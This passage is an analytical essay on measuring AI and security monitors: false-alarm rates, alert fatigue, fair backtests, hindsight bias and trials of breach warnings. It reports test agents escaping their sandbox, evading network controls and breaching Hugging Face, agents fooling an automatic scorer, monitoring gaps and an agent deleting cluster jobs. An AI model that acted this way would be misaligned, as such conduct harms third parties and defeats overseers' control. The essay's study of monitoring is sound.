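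In cybersecurity the overlap is greater. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, scans the network, guesses passwords and copies data to prove that the break-in worked. An intruder does the same things. The main difference is the client's permission, which the AI provider usually can't see. The operators of the GTG-1002 campaign took advantage of this by telling Claude they worked for security firms.

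Providers that refuse anything that looks like an attack will also refuse people defending against one. Commercial models refused to analyse the logs of the July intrusion because the providers' safeguards, in Hugging Face's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The refusals were false alarms, and they delayed Hugging Face while it was still working out which passwords the attacker had stolen. The attacker faced no such refusals, because OpenAI had left its customer safeguards off for the test. Hugging Face had correctly written at the time that no usage policy restricted the attacker's model, whichever model it was.

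Hugging Face advises other defenders to check a capable model and set it up on their own machines before they need it. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face did not argue that providers should drop their safeguards. Many smaller organisations couldn't easily follow this advice because they have neither the hardware nor anyone to set up the model.

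Providers can check who a customer is in advance, but they can't trust everyone who claims to be responding to an incident, because attackers would make the same claim. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic offered one model in two forms. Fable 5 had broad safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available by invitation to organisations securing critical software. Checking in advance helps defenders who join before an attack, but does little for a company that first seeks access after discovering an intrusion. A thief who steals an invited organisation's key also gets the same privileges.

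### Alert fatigue

At a precision of 0.1%, a reviewer who checks 50 alerts a day will see one real attack every 20 working days on average. Reviewers find it hard to give the thousandth alert the same attention as the first, and dismissing it without looking will almost always be correct. Security staff call this loss of attention alert fatigue.

Axelsson predicted that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms if too small a share of them were real, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. He had no measurements to support this, but he cited old advice that the best time to get past a burglar alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Staff who get only two alerts a day, for example, might still stop reading them if none had been real for a year.

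OpenAI responds to this problem by letting only alerts about frontier training wake someone at night. Other alerts wait for working hours, and the company has switched off paging for internal use of its coding tool Codex, Diario TI reports. The monitors still cover that traffic. This sensibly saves people's attention for the most important alerts, but it creates predictable gaps. An alert raised at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. At Hugging Face, less than 58 hours passed between the first leak of secrets and the intruder's last action.

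If a monitor's measured false alarm rate is higher than its users will tolerate, they will turn the alerts off and get no warning from it, however early it could have warned them.

### Blocked users and stored conversations

When a monitor blocks requests automatically, its false alarms interrupt customers instead of taking up reviewers' time. In the example, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would interrupt 10,000 harmless sessions a day. Someone who runs 20 sessions each working day would have about a one in three chance of being wrongly blocked at least once in a month. Most people would find this a nuisance, but they could rephrase the request or try again.

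False alarms affect some users more than others. A malware analyst may be blocked every day, while a novelist may never be. A product with an average false-alarm rate of 0.1% can therefore be nearly unusable for the security professionals who protect everyone else. To learn how much harm false alarms do, a provider would have to measure the rate separately for this group.

It also matters whether anyone reviews the block. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on some customers' agents, and it can pause a conversation. According to Diario TI, this version doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, though business customers can receive the alerts themselves. This spares customers from having strangers routinely read their work, but it also means that a customer whose conversation is wrongly paused can't count on a person at OpenAI to notice the mistake.

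Most remedies for false alarms reduce privacy because they need more data. To score an account or link signals over weeks, a provider has to keep conversations it could otherwise delete. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, and the blog post on its August report predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave as a result.

Human review exposes more private information. If only 0.1% of alerts are real and reviewers open every one, 999 of every 1,000 conversations they read belong to people who have done nothing wrong. These conversations may include company secrets or medical details. A good cascade reduces this harm because software discards most of the false alerts before a person sees them, but the provider still has to store the conversations, and an intruder might want to steal them.

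Keeping too few records also causes problems. In one case from Anthropic's August report, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company's logging and automated monitoring did not cover the employee who had started the agent, so staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

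## Testing a monitor against past incidents

Stored records also let a company run its current monitor on an old attack to see when it would have raised an alert. This test, called a backtest, uses a real attack and puts nobody at risk. But the people who run it know how the attack ended, and that knowledge can easily make the monitor look better than it is.

### How to run a fair backtest

Suppose OpenAI wanted to backtest a monitor on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. A fair test would go like this:

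1. Fix the critical point and the alert rule before seeing any results. The critical point could be 04:38 on 11 July, when one of Hugging Face's servers first disclosed its secrets. The alert rule defines what counts as a warning, for example a page to the on-call team that names the right test run. An entry in a log that nobody reads should not count.
2. Freeze the monitor, including its model, instructions, thresholds and the list of records it reads. Remove anything the developers learned from the incident, such as an instruction to look for messages hidden in folder names. If nobody can say what they learned, use a version saved before the incident.
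3. Replay the records in order, and let the monitor see each one only when it would have arrived.
4. Mix in several weeks of ordinary activity from the same systems, including other hacking tests, and count the false alarms.
5. Add a realistic response time. On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, which is a better guide than the company's targets.
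6. Report every result, including misses, late alerts and the number of versions tried. If a team tries twenty versions of a monitor and publishes the best score, part of that score is luck.

A fair replay of a past incident has to run the monitor at the same points as in real use. METR and Redwood Research found that the monitor OpenAI used for its coding agents until July reviewed an agent's work only when the agent handed control back to the user, Diario TI reports. An agent that kept working could put off the review indefinitely. About 10% of the coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may also have gone unread between May and July. A replay that fed the monitor every command as it happened would not have revealed either problem. OpenAI now reviews this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory, according to NDTV Profit, so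 a replay of the current system would have to run the monitor at those points.

### OpenAI's replay of the July intrusion

In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that the monitor it had by then deployed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The report does not explain how OpenAI worked this out. In October, the company described running the agents' recorded behaviour through its current monitors. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Diario TI. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes this would have let its staff step in "well before our models were able to access external services".

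That belief is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's chronology. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server exposed its secrets. If the simulated alert had come half an hour after they reached the internet, "more than 30 hours" would be a strange way to describe the lead time. The figures fit better with an alert on the night of 9 July, when an agent that had taken over the machine hosting its sandbox got around OpenAI's network controls. By then, agents had been running code in a Modal customer's application for about half a day and had used leaked credentials to store files in someone's account at another company. On this reading, the alert would have come in time to protect Hugging Face but too late to protect the Modal customer.

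Thirty hours is plenty of time to respond, since even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have left a full day to spare. But a replay tests only the monitor, so anyone relying on it has to assume that staff would act on the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's staff had a real alert and advised that the run could continue.

It is also unclear whether the alert would have reached anyone at night. The August report says the most severe alerts will page someone at any hour, but OpenAI now limits round-the-clock paging to frontier training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. 9 July was a Thursday, so an alert held overnight could still have reached someone in San Francisco on Friday morning, about half a day before the breach. If the alert had come a day later, it could have waited until Monday.

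OpenAI made a similar claim about auto-review, a mode of its coding tool Codex in which a second model checks commands that need special permissions and can block them. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested, how it chose them or what share it counts as "most".

Blocking is harder to test on past incidents than alerting, because the recorded agent cannot respond to a new block. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent on 9 July, the agent found another way out. A replay is reliable only up to the first block, because the agent would then have done something that is not in the records. Stopping most attempts may not be enough when agents share what they find. If a reviewer blocks 90% of attempts and 20 agents independently try the same thing, there is an 88% chance that at least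 one succeeds.

OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its customer products would have flagged the models' answers in this test as unsafe. This is very weak evidence that the safeguards would give early warning, because the test asks for working attacks on software, and they would flag even an agent that was doing what it was told.

The August report gives no false alarm rate for the reasoning monitor and does not say whether the developers tuned it on the incident. It does say that OpenAI improved how well its retrospective reviews of old training runs find this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". Those reviews are separate from the live monitor, but OpenAI could easily have applied lessons from one to the other. Diario TI reports that OpenAI uses recorded incidents to evaluate its monitors and has published no independent validation of the replay. The outside investigation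 by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

The claim supports the conclusion that the records contained enough evidence for a language model to recognise the escape within about half an hour. This fits outside researchers' finding that the agents often described openly in their reasoning what they were doing. Together, these findings make it much harder to argue that nobody could have detected the attack before the breach. But the claim doesn't show how often the monitor would catch other attacks or flag harmless runs.

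The September 2026 case, in which a monitor flagged a model's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, is better evidence in one respect, because the monitor raised the alert before anyone knew about the escape.

Outsiders have less data for running their own tests. Hugging Face has published an interactive replay of 17,613 attacker actions, with live credentials, hostnames and other identifying details removed or made generic. The replay leaves out the ordinary activity around those actions, so nobody can use it to measure false alarms. Elastic, a company that sells security software, used public reports and mock data to replay the intrusion through its own alert-linking product. Elastic says this is not a one-to-one replay of Hugging Face's telemetry. It shows how the product would present such an attack, but not when the product would have raised an alert on a busy day.

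### The effect of knowing the outcome

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Telling people that a particular outcome had occurred made them rate it as more likely and changed which facts in the account they thought mattered, even when what he told them was false. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they largely failed.

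Roberta Wohlstetter had described the same difficulty in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American intelligence had many signs of a coming Japanese attack in late 1941, but they were mixed with many others that pointed to different targets or to nothing. She called the useful signs "signals" and the rest "noise", and argued that they are easy to tell apart only after the event.

Hindsight distorts a backtest most when someone has to judge whether staff would have understood an ambiguous alert, such as the one about the port sweep on 27 June.

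A company can reduce this problem with a blind review. It would mix the alerts from the replay with alerts from uneventful weeks and ask experienced staff which ones they would escalate. The monitor would get credit only for alerts they picked. The reviewers must not recognise the incident, which is difficult with one this famous, so the company would have to change names and dates or use a less well-known case.

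### Training on data from the future

Hindsight can also distort tests of machine-learning monitors. If developers train a monitor on records from August and test it on an attack from July, it may do well because those records, which did not exist in July, include the attacker's methods.

Researchers have studied this mistake in software that detects malicious Android apps. Published detectors had scored as high as 0.99, where 1 is perfect, according to *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024). That paper extends *Tesseract* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019), which tested three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years and confirmed that earlier results were biased.

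Pendlebury and colleagues set out three rules for a fair test:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android features they use, and appear to detect malware.
- The test data must contain a realistic share of malicious apps.

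All three rules apply to monitors of AI agents. The rule about matching periods is easy to break by accident. For example, a company might take its attack records from July and its ordinary records from November, having installed a new logging system in between. A monitor could then separate the two sets perfectly by looking at the format of the logs.

Tests on past incidents can also mislead when the monitor is built on a language model, because its training data may include accounts of the incident. News reports and technical timelines of the July intrusion are widely available online, and a model trained on them might recognise the attack from a folder name. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Sol, as some of OpenAI's are, should largely avoid this because Sol already existed at the time of the attack and was involved in it. The monitor's instructions could still contain lessons from the incident.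 For newer models, testers could change the recognisable details and check whether the monitor still raises the alert at the same point in the attack.

### Attacks that differ from the ones on file

A company can replay only the attacks that somebody found, and these tend to be the ones its monitors are good at finding. Suppose attackers carry out 40 noisy intrusions and 60 quiet ones, and the company's old monitor found all the noisy ones and 5 of the quiet ones. A new monitor that catches every noisy intrusion and no quiet ones would detect 40 of the 45 known intrusions, or 89%, but only 40% of all the intrusions that took place.

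To correct for this, the company needs incidents found in other ways, such as through victims' reports or staff searches of old transcripts. OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged activity can also supply some incidents, but it will seldom include a rare attack.

Old incidents also become less useful as attackers change. Pendlebury and colleagues use "time decay" to describe a detector's gradual loss of accuracy on newer malware, and they tested remedies such as having people label a few new examples for retraining. Malware authors have to rewrite their programs to cause this decay, but switching to a new model is enough to cause it with AI agents.

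The July agents were an easy case for a monitor that reads reasoning. In its technical report, OpenAI describes their reasoning as "highly explicit" about their attempts to fool the automatic scorer, and it found no case of them changing the logs that its monitors read. Newer models have much more control over what they write in their reasoning. A monitor could catch the July agents in a replay and still fail against GPT-6.2 Astra, so testers should report which generation of models their incidents come from.

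Human attackers deliberately change their methods to avoid detection. Once they learn that a monitor looks for bulk downloads, they can copy a database slowly instead, and records of past attacks won't include that change. Elastic also says it does not claim to cover agent software built to evade its rules.

### How little ten incidents can show

Suppose a company runs a flawless backtest on ten incidents and the monitor catches all ten. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent incidents is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

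*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Incidents tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A monitor that catches all ten incidents in a test could still miss about one attack in four. OpenAI's replay covers only one incident, so by itself it would rule out almost no miss rates. Hundreds of agents took part in that incident, but they shared their methods and worked in the same environment, so they count as much closer to one case than to hundreds.

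Timely detection is even harder to establish. If the monitor alerts in all ten cases but only seven alerts leave enough time to respond, the true timely detection rate could be as low as 39%. In Anthropic's test, the second stage of its monitoring forwarded four of five hidden transcripts, so that stage's true miss rate could be as high as 66%.

The same caution applies to false alarms. A monitor that raises none during 30 days of ordinary activity could still average one every ten days. A security team could easily handle that rate, but the same monitor on a thousand similar systems could produce a hundred false alarms a day.

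These limits assume that the incidents are a random sample of the attacks the monitor will face. Published incidents are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. Few companies will ever have 59 serious incidents to test on.

### Staged attacks with a known start

Testers can get a larger sample by staging attacks themselves. They know when each attack began, can repeat it a hundred times with variations, and can let it run until it reaches the critical point. They can also include quiet attacks that would never have appeared in the company's files because its monitors would have missed them.

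OpenAI already does something close to this. To test its containment, it has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Logging when the monitors react to each attempt would also test lead time.

Staged attacks can also reveal weaknesses that no past attacker has used. METR and Redwood Research found two settings that a user's software could send with its requests to switch off monitoring for new agents. A replay would have revealed this only if an earlier agent had used those settings. Diario TI reports that by late October, OpenAI had fixed most of the flaws the two groups found and was still working on one.

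A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can run a whole intrusion, from the first scan to the theft. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test had no security team on duty. An exercise with one could record the alert, the response and the critical point, and so measure the usable margin directly.

Public benchmarks seldom do this. SHADE-Arena (2025) gives an agent a hidden harmful goal in simulated office and technical tasks. It measures how well a monitor can tell sabotage from honest work, but not how early. StepShield, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, does record when the first alert comes, but in agent steps rather than minutes. Steps are a reasonable unit for comparing monitors, but a security team also needs to know how long those steps take.

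The main weakness of staged attacks is that models and people may recognize them as tests. OpenAI warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. A team that knows a drill is under way will answer its alerts quickly, so hiding the attack in normal traffic without telling the staff gives a much better estimate of their response time.

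Staged attacks are also limited by what the testers can imagine. Probably no one at OpenAI would have designed an exercise in which hundreds of agents built a message board out of folder names.

### Forecasts logged before the event

Once someone else has recorded an alert, hindsight cannot change it. Two programmes run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, scored warnings that were recorded this way, but neither dealt with AI attackers.

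A team led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS, a system that forecast protests and other civil unrest in Latin America from news, social media and other public sources. From late 2012 it automatically sent out warnings, each with a probability and a predicted date, place, type of event and group of people involved. The research organisation MITRE separately used newspapers to compile a list of actual events. The scorers matched each warning to at most one event on the list.

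They measured lead time from the moment EMBERS sent the warning to the moment a newspaper reported the event. *EMBERS at 4 Years* (Muthiah and colleagues, 2016) gives these results:

| | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead time | 3.89 days | 7.54 days | 9.76 days |
| Share of warnings that matched an event | 59% | 94% | 87% |
| Share of events with a matching warning | 80% | 65% | 79% |

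The lead times beat IARPA's targets of one, three and seven days. But lead time was measured up to the news report, so a warning could count as early even if the protest had already begun. The average also covers only events that EMBERS forecast. And some of the system's success came from finding public calls to protest by people who often want publicity, whereas intruders don't announce their plans on social media.

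IARPA's CAUSE programme tried to do the same for cyberattacks. Research teams sent warnings of attacks on particular organisations, and scored them against those organisations' own records of incidents such as malicious emails and malware. One system from the programme, DARKMENTION, learned which discussions on hacker forums tended to come before attacks. Almukaynizi and colleagues (2018) reported that its warnings preceded attacks by three days on average. The system beat simple baselines by about 45% for one company and 57% for another on a standard measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false warnings.

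Those comparisons with a baseline matter more than the three days. A large company receives malicious emails so often that predicting one next week will nearly always be correct, whatever is happening on hacker forums. The organisations recorded only the attacks they noticed, so a correct forecast of an unnoticed attack would have counted as a false alarm.

Serious intrusions by AI agents are much rarer than protests or malicious emails, so it could take years to log enough of them to measure how often a monitor detects them in time. But AI companies could start recording now with little effort. Each day, a company could compute a digital fingerprint of its full alert log and send it to an outside reviewer. The reviewer couldn't learn anything about the alerts from the fingerprint, but could later use it to check whether anyone had changed the log. When an incident came to light months later,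 the reviewer could open the log and see what the monitor had flagged at the time, along with everything else it had flagged that week.

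## Estimating harm that was prevented

A tamper-proof log could prove that a monitor raised an alert before the critical point, but not that the alert did any good. Prevented harm is a difference:

prevented harm = harm without the warning − harm with the warning

After a warning, we can observe the harm that occurred, but not the harm that would have occurred without the warning. Once a hospital has cancelled a stolen password, nobody can find out what the thief would have done with it. Detection lead time is a partial substitute, since a warning that arrives after the critical point can't have prevented the harm. But a timely warning may have prevented nothing either, because the thief might have lost interest or the hospital's staff might have noticed the login an hour later.

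### When a good warning looks like a mistake

If OpenAI had stopped its hacking test after the port-sweep alert of 27 June 2026 and not resumed it until staff understood what the agents were doing, the Hugging Face breach would probably not have happened. But nobody would have known that stopping the test had prevented a breach. Staff would have remembered losing several weeks of work over a routine alert, and some might have argued for a less sensitive monitor.

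A warning that works removes the best evidence that it was needed. This problem, called the warning paradox, also distorts a monitor's statistics. If 20 of 100 alerts concern real intrusions and the team stops 15 of them, damage follows only 5 alerts. A reviewer who counts an alert as false whenever no damage follows would calculate a precision of 5% instead of 20%. If the team stopped all 20 intrusions, the calculated precision would be zero.

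Reviewers can avoid most of this difficulty by asking whether an intruder was there rather than whether damage followed. Malware on a server or a stolen password in use is good evidence of an intruder, even if the attack went no further. However, there is less evidence to find when the alert comes earlier.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a warning prevented harm whenever no harm followed. Under that assumption, nothing could count as evidence that a warning was useless. Public claims about prevented attacks may rest on this mistake, and companies and agencies have reasons to make them sound impressive, so it helps to state the assumption behind each claim about what would have happened without the warning.

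### Google's Big Sleep claim

Big Sleep is a Google AI agent that searches software for unknown vulnerabilities. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) announced in July 2025 that the agent had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that only attackers had known about. According to Walker, Google had predicted that attackers were about to use the flaw and was "able to cut it off beforehand".

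The claim assumes that the attackers would soon have used the flaw, that it would have worked against somebody, and that nobody else would have fixed it first. Some evidence supports the first assumption. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing a zero-day, an attack on a flaw the software's developers don't know about. The analysts couldn't tell which flaw it was, so they passed their clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Google declined to name the attackers or describe the clues.

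There is much less evidence on harm. SQLite's maintainers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the flaw might help an attacker "who can inject arbitrary SQL statements into an application". Someone who can already run their own database commands often has deep access to the application, so the flaw may have mattered mostly as one step in a longer attack. Google did not estimate the number of likely victims or say whether the attackers were using AI. The prevented harm could be anything from nothing to a serious espionage campaign.

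### The AI-developed zero-day of May 2026

Google was more cautious in May 2026, when its Threat Intelligence Group reported that well-known criminals had been planning a mass attack together, and that Google's discovery of one of their exploits "may have prevented its use". The exploit was a script to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the script, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw.

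Any estimate of the harm prevented here assumes that the criminals would have carried out their plan before anyone else fixed the flaw. That is fairly plausible, since they had a finished exploit and there were signs of a plan. The size of the attack is harder to guess, because the script works only for someone who already has a valid username and password. The damage would have depended on how many working logins the criminals had, and Google gives no figure. After the flaw was fixed, they still had those logins and could try them on systems without two-factor authentication.

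Google's summary is unclear about whether anyone had already used the exploit. It describes a criminal "using" it, then says the group "planned to use it". Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, written four months later, also calls the mass attack "planned". If there were a few early victims, their losses would be the best available guide to how much damage the full campaign would have done.

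### CISA's $9 billion

The largest public claim comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps organisations defend their networks. It concerns ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's data and demand payment. CISA collects tips from security researchers and companies about intruders who seem to be preparing such an attack, and warns the network's owner. When CISA launched the scheme publicly in March 2023, Romans, an official there, wrote that it was already reducing harm. SecurityWeek's *CISA Gets Proactive With New Pre-Ransomware Alerts* reported that "many" of the first 60 or so organisations it warned had stopped the attack before losing data, but gave no figure.

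By August 2025 CISA had sent about 4,300 warnings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, David Stern, who ran the scheme, said the agency estimated that the warnings had saved victims more than $9 billion in costs from disruption, incident response and litigation. In *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*, DeGrazia words the same estimate more cautiously, as damage the warnings were "potentially preventing".

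Nine billion dollars over 4,300 warnings is about $2.1 million per warning. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* cites an industry average of $1.85 million to recover from a ransomware attack. At that average, the warnings would have saved just under $8 billion if every one had prevented an attack. The $9 billion estimate therefore seems to depend on the assumption that nearly every warned organisation would otherwise have suffered an attack and nearly every warning worked, or that the prevented attacks were unusually expensive.

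Some of the attacks CISA warned about might have cost far more than the $1.85 million average. CISA credits one warning with preventing a $350 million attack on a mass transport organisation, according to The HIPAA Journal's *CISA Pre-Ransomware Alerts Helped 154 Healthcare Organizations Save Millions in Costs*. The average may also leave out costs that CISA counts, such as litigation. But if a few large cases make up much of the total, the estimate depends heavily on what would have happened in those cases without the warnings.

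Some of the warnings probably didn't work. The HIPAA Journal reports that some arrived after the criminals had encrypted the files. CISA usually warns a victim on the day it gets the tip and can do so in less than an hour, but DeGrazia notes that ransomware crews can gain control of a network within eight or nine minutes of getting in. Some recipients also suspect that the call is a scam.

A count of warnings can become a count of prevented attacks, as in one of CISA's success stories. CISA says that early alerts "prevented ransomware encryption in at least 154 healthcare organizations in 2023", but The HIPAA Journal gives 154 as the number of healthcare organisations that received a warning.

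A better estimate would make each assumption visible. The figures below are guesses, chosen to show the method:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 4,300 | 4,300 |
| Share that would have led to a damaging attack | 30% | 80% |
| Share of those attacks that the warning stopped | 25% | 75% |
| Average cost of an attack | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Prevented harm | $0.3 billion | $6.5 billion |

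The range is wide because nobody has measured the two shares. CISA itself once wrote that the scheme had probably saved "hundreds of millions to billions of dollars", which is closer to what the evidence can support than $9 billion.

The scheme may still be well worth its cost. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Stern was the only employee sending the warnings, and even the low estimate would far exceed one salary.

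### Two biases from cancer screening

Doctors have long had a similar problem with cancer screening. Patients whose cancer is found by screening usually live longer after diagnosis than patients who went to a doctor with symptoms, but this doesn't prove that screening helped them. Part of the gap is due to lead-time bias. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis makes it look longer even if the patient dies on the same day they would have died without screening.

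The same thing can happen with a monitor. Take an attacker who breaks in on day 0 and steals a database on day 20, at a company where nobody has the authority to disconnect the server:

| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | day 18 | day 6 |
| Theft | day 20 | day 20 |
| Time from detection to damage | 2 days | 14 days |
| Still unharmed a week after detection | no | yes |

The new monitor looks much better on both measures, but the company loses the same data on the same day because staff don't act during the extra twelve days.

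Statisticians can try to correct for the bias. Catalog of Bias' *Lead time bias* describes a method that estimates how much sooner screening found each patient's cancer and subtracts that time from the patient's survival. When researchers applied it to a Swedish trial of breast screening, estimated survival fell. A simpler solution for monitors is to compare total losses over the same period in organisations with and without the monitor, including losses from attacks that nobody detected in time.

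The other bias is length bias. The US National Cancer Institute explains that screening disproportionately finds slow-growing cancers because they spend longer in the body before causing symptoms. Slow attacks are easier to catch for the same reason. If a company checks its logs once a week, it will notice every two-week intrusion but only about one in seven of those that last a day. With 100 attacks of each kind, almost nine in ten of those it catches will be slow. If slow attackers also tend to be less skilled or less determined, the detected attacks will do less harm than the missed ones even if the alerts make no difference.

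In the extreme case, called overdiagnosis, screening finds a cancer that would never have troubled the patient. Some intrusions would likewise have done no harm if left alone. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. A provider that bans an account whose agent was failing can truthfully say it disrupted an attack, but the ban may have prevented no harm.

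### Letting chance decide who gets a warning

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out what would have happened without a warning. For example, an agency might find 2,000 organisations with the same weakness and warn 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Suppose attackers hit 20 of the warned organisations and 50 of the others over the next six months. Because the groups were chosen at random, 50 is a fair estimate of how many warned organisations would have been hit without the warning. The warnings therefore prevented about 30 attacks.

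The groups will also differ a little by luck. The usual formula for the uncertainty in a difference between two shares gives

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0082

and 1.96 times that, in either direction, gives a 95% range of roughly 14 to 46 prevented attacks. At $1.85 million each, the saving would be about $55 million, with a range of $26 million to $85 million before allowing for any doubt about the average cost.

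Without the unwarned group, the agency could only have reported that 980 of the 1,000 organisations it warned had escaped attack. That figure would have greatly overstated the effect of the warnings, because 950 of those organisations would have escaped anyway and the warnings protected only the other 30.

Small trials are much less informative. If the agency had found 2 attacks among 100 warned organisations and 5 among 100 others, the rates would be the same, but the range would run from 8 attacks prevented to 2 caused, so the agency could not rule out that the warnings did nothing.

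### What real trials have found

Researchers have run several trials of security warnings, and the results show that intuition can be badly wrong. None of the trials involved AI attackers, and most concerned weaknesses or old infections rather than an active intruder.

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers of a European internet provider who had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment. Some of the customers were in a randomised trial. When the provider cut an infected customer off from most of the internet and displayed instructions for removing the malware, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Customers who only got an email did no better than those who got nothing. Yet 58% to 74% of infections disappeared in the groups that got no warning, probably because Mirai often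 doesn't survive a restart. If the provider had emailed everyone and kept no control group, it would have credited its emails with most of those recoveries.

Another project seems to have made the same mistake. It reported that telling network operators about a weakness that lets attackers fake their internet address raised the rate of fixes by about half. Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, later tested such warnings on 2,320 operators with a control group. They varied the wording and the channel, and sent some messages through a trusted national response team in Brazil. Some operators fixed the weakness, but no warned group did significantly better than the unwarned one.

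Other warnings have worked well. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment on 4,754 websites that were breaking data protection rules. Of the owners who were sent a letter from legal researchers about their legal obligations, 76.3% fixed the problem, compared with 33.9% of those sent an email from computer scientists about privacy and 9.2% of those who weren't contacted.

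In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues warned the owners of 581 hacked German websites but not the owners of 205 others. Over eight weeks of observation, the warned sites took about 40 days on average to recover and the unwarned ones about 52. Whether the warning came from a university, the hosting company or the government made no measurable difference. After two messages, 58% of the warned sites were still hacked, and many owners told interviewers that they had overlooked the emails or taken them for spam.

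A warning can therefore have a large effect or none, and this seems to depend partly on whether the recipient has to act. An organisation that learns of a live intruder has a stronger motive to act than the owner of a slightly insecure website. CISA's warnings might therefore be expected to do better than most of these, although this is an inference, not a measured result.

Most of these trials also don't measure harm. Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues*, describe the usual procedure, in which researchers scan the internet for a weakness, warn the owners and scan again to count the fixes. But some fixed weaknesses would never have attracted an attacker, and some fixes don't last. Google's *Helping webmasters re-secure their sites* reports that attackers got back into 12% of cleaned websites within 30 days.

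In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues came closer by measuring abuse itself. They studied 1,262 firms in Asia and sent half of them reports on how much spam and how many phishing sites were coming from their networks, with a public ranking against their peers. Spam from the warned firms fell significantly compared with the others, but there was no overall effect on phishing sites. A trial that counted only security upgrades could have missed this difference between spam and phishing.

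### The ethics of withholding a warning

Testing warnings against a control group means not telling some people about a danger they are exposed to. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes a trial in online advertising that didn't warn its control group until the end. The paper defends the delay as the least risky design that could give valid results. If the researchers had warned the control companies sooner, those companies might also have pressed their business partners to fix the problem, and nobody could have told which warning had worked. The paper adds that delayed treatment is common in trials where far more is at stake, and that reliable results would protect many more companies later.

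This argument is reasonable for a weakness that has existed for years, but much less convincing when an intruder is already inside. Patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part, whereas a company in the control group doesn't know there is a trial. Hennig and colleagues never put schools, hospitals, doctors or lawyers in their control group. That was the decent choice, but it meant the warned and unwarned sites were not fully comparable.

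Researchers can learn a good deal about the effect of warnings by staggering them, which leaves no one unwarned for long. After the disclosure in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed secrets on many web servers, researchers emailed half of the affected network contacts on 28 April and the rest on 7 May. Just before the second batch, 39.5% of the first group had begun to fix their servers, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting. Within a few weeks, both groups had reached about 57%. The early warning protected some networks about a week sooner but didn't change how many acted in the end.

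Even a short delay could be disastrous during an active intrusion. An agency could instead warn everyone immediately and randomise the method, such as phone or email, with or without a follow-up call an hour later. It would learn which method prevents more attacks, but not how many attacks warnings prevent in total. When tips arrive faster than staff can handle them, some victims have to wait anyway. Choosing at random among equally urgent cases would be no less fair than working down the list, and would let the agency estimate the effect of an hour's delay.

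### Estimates without a trial

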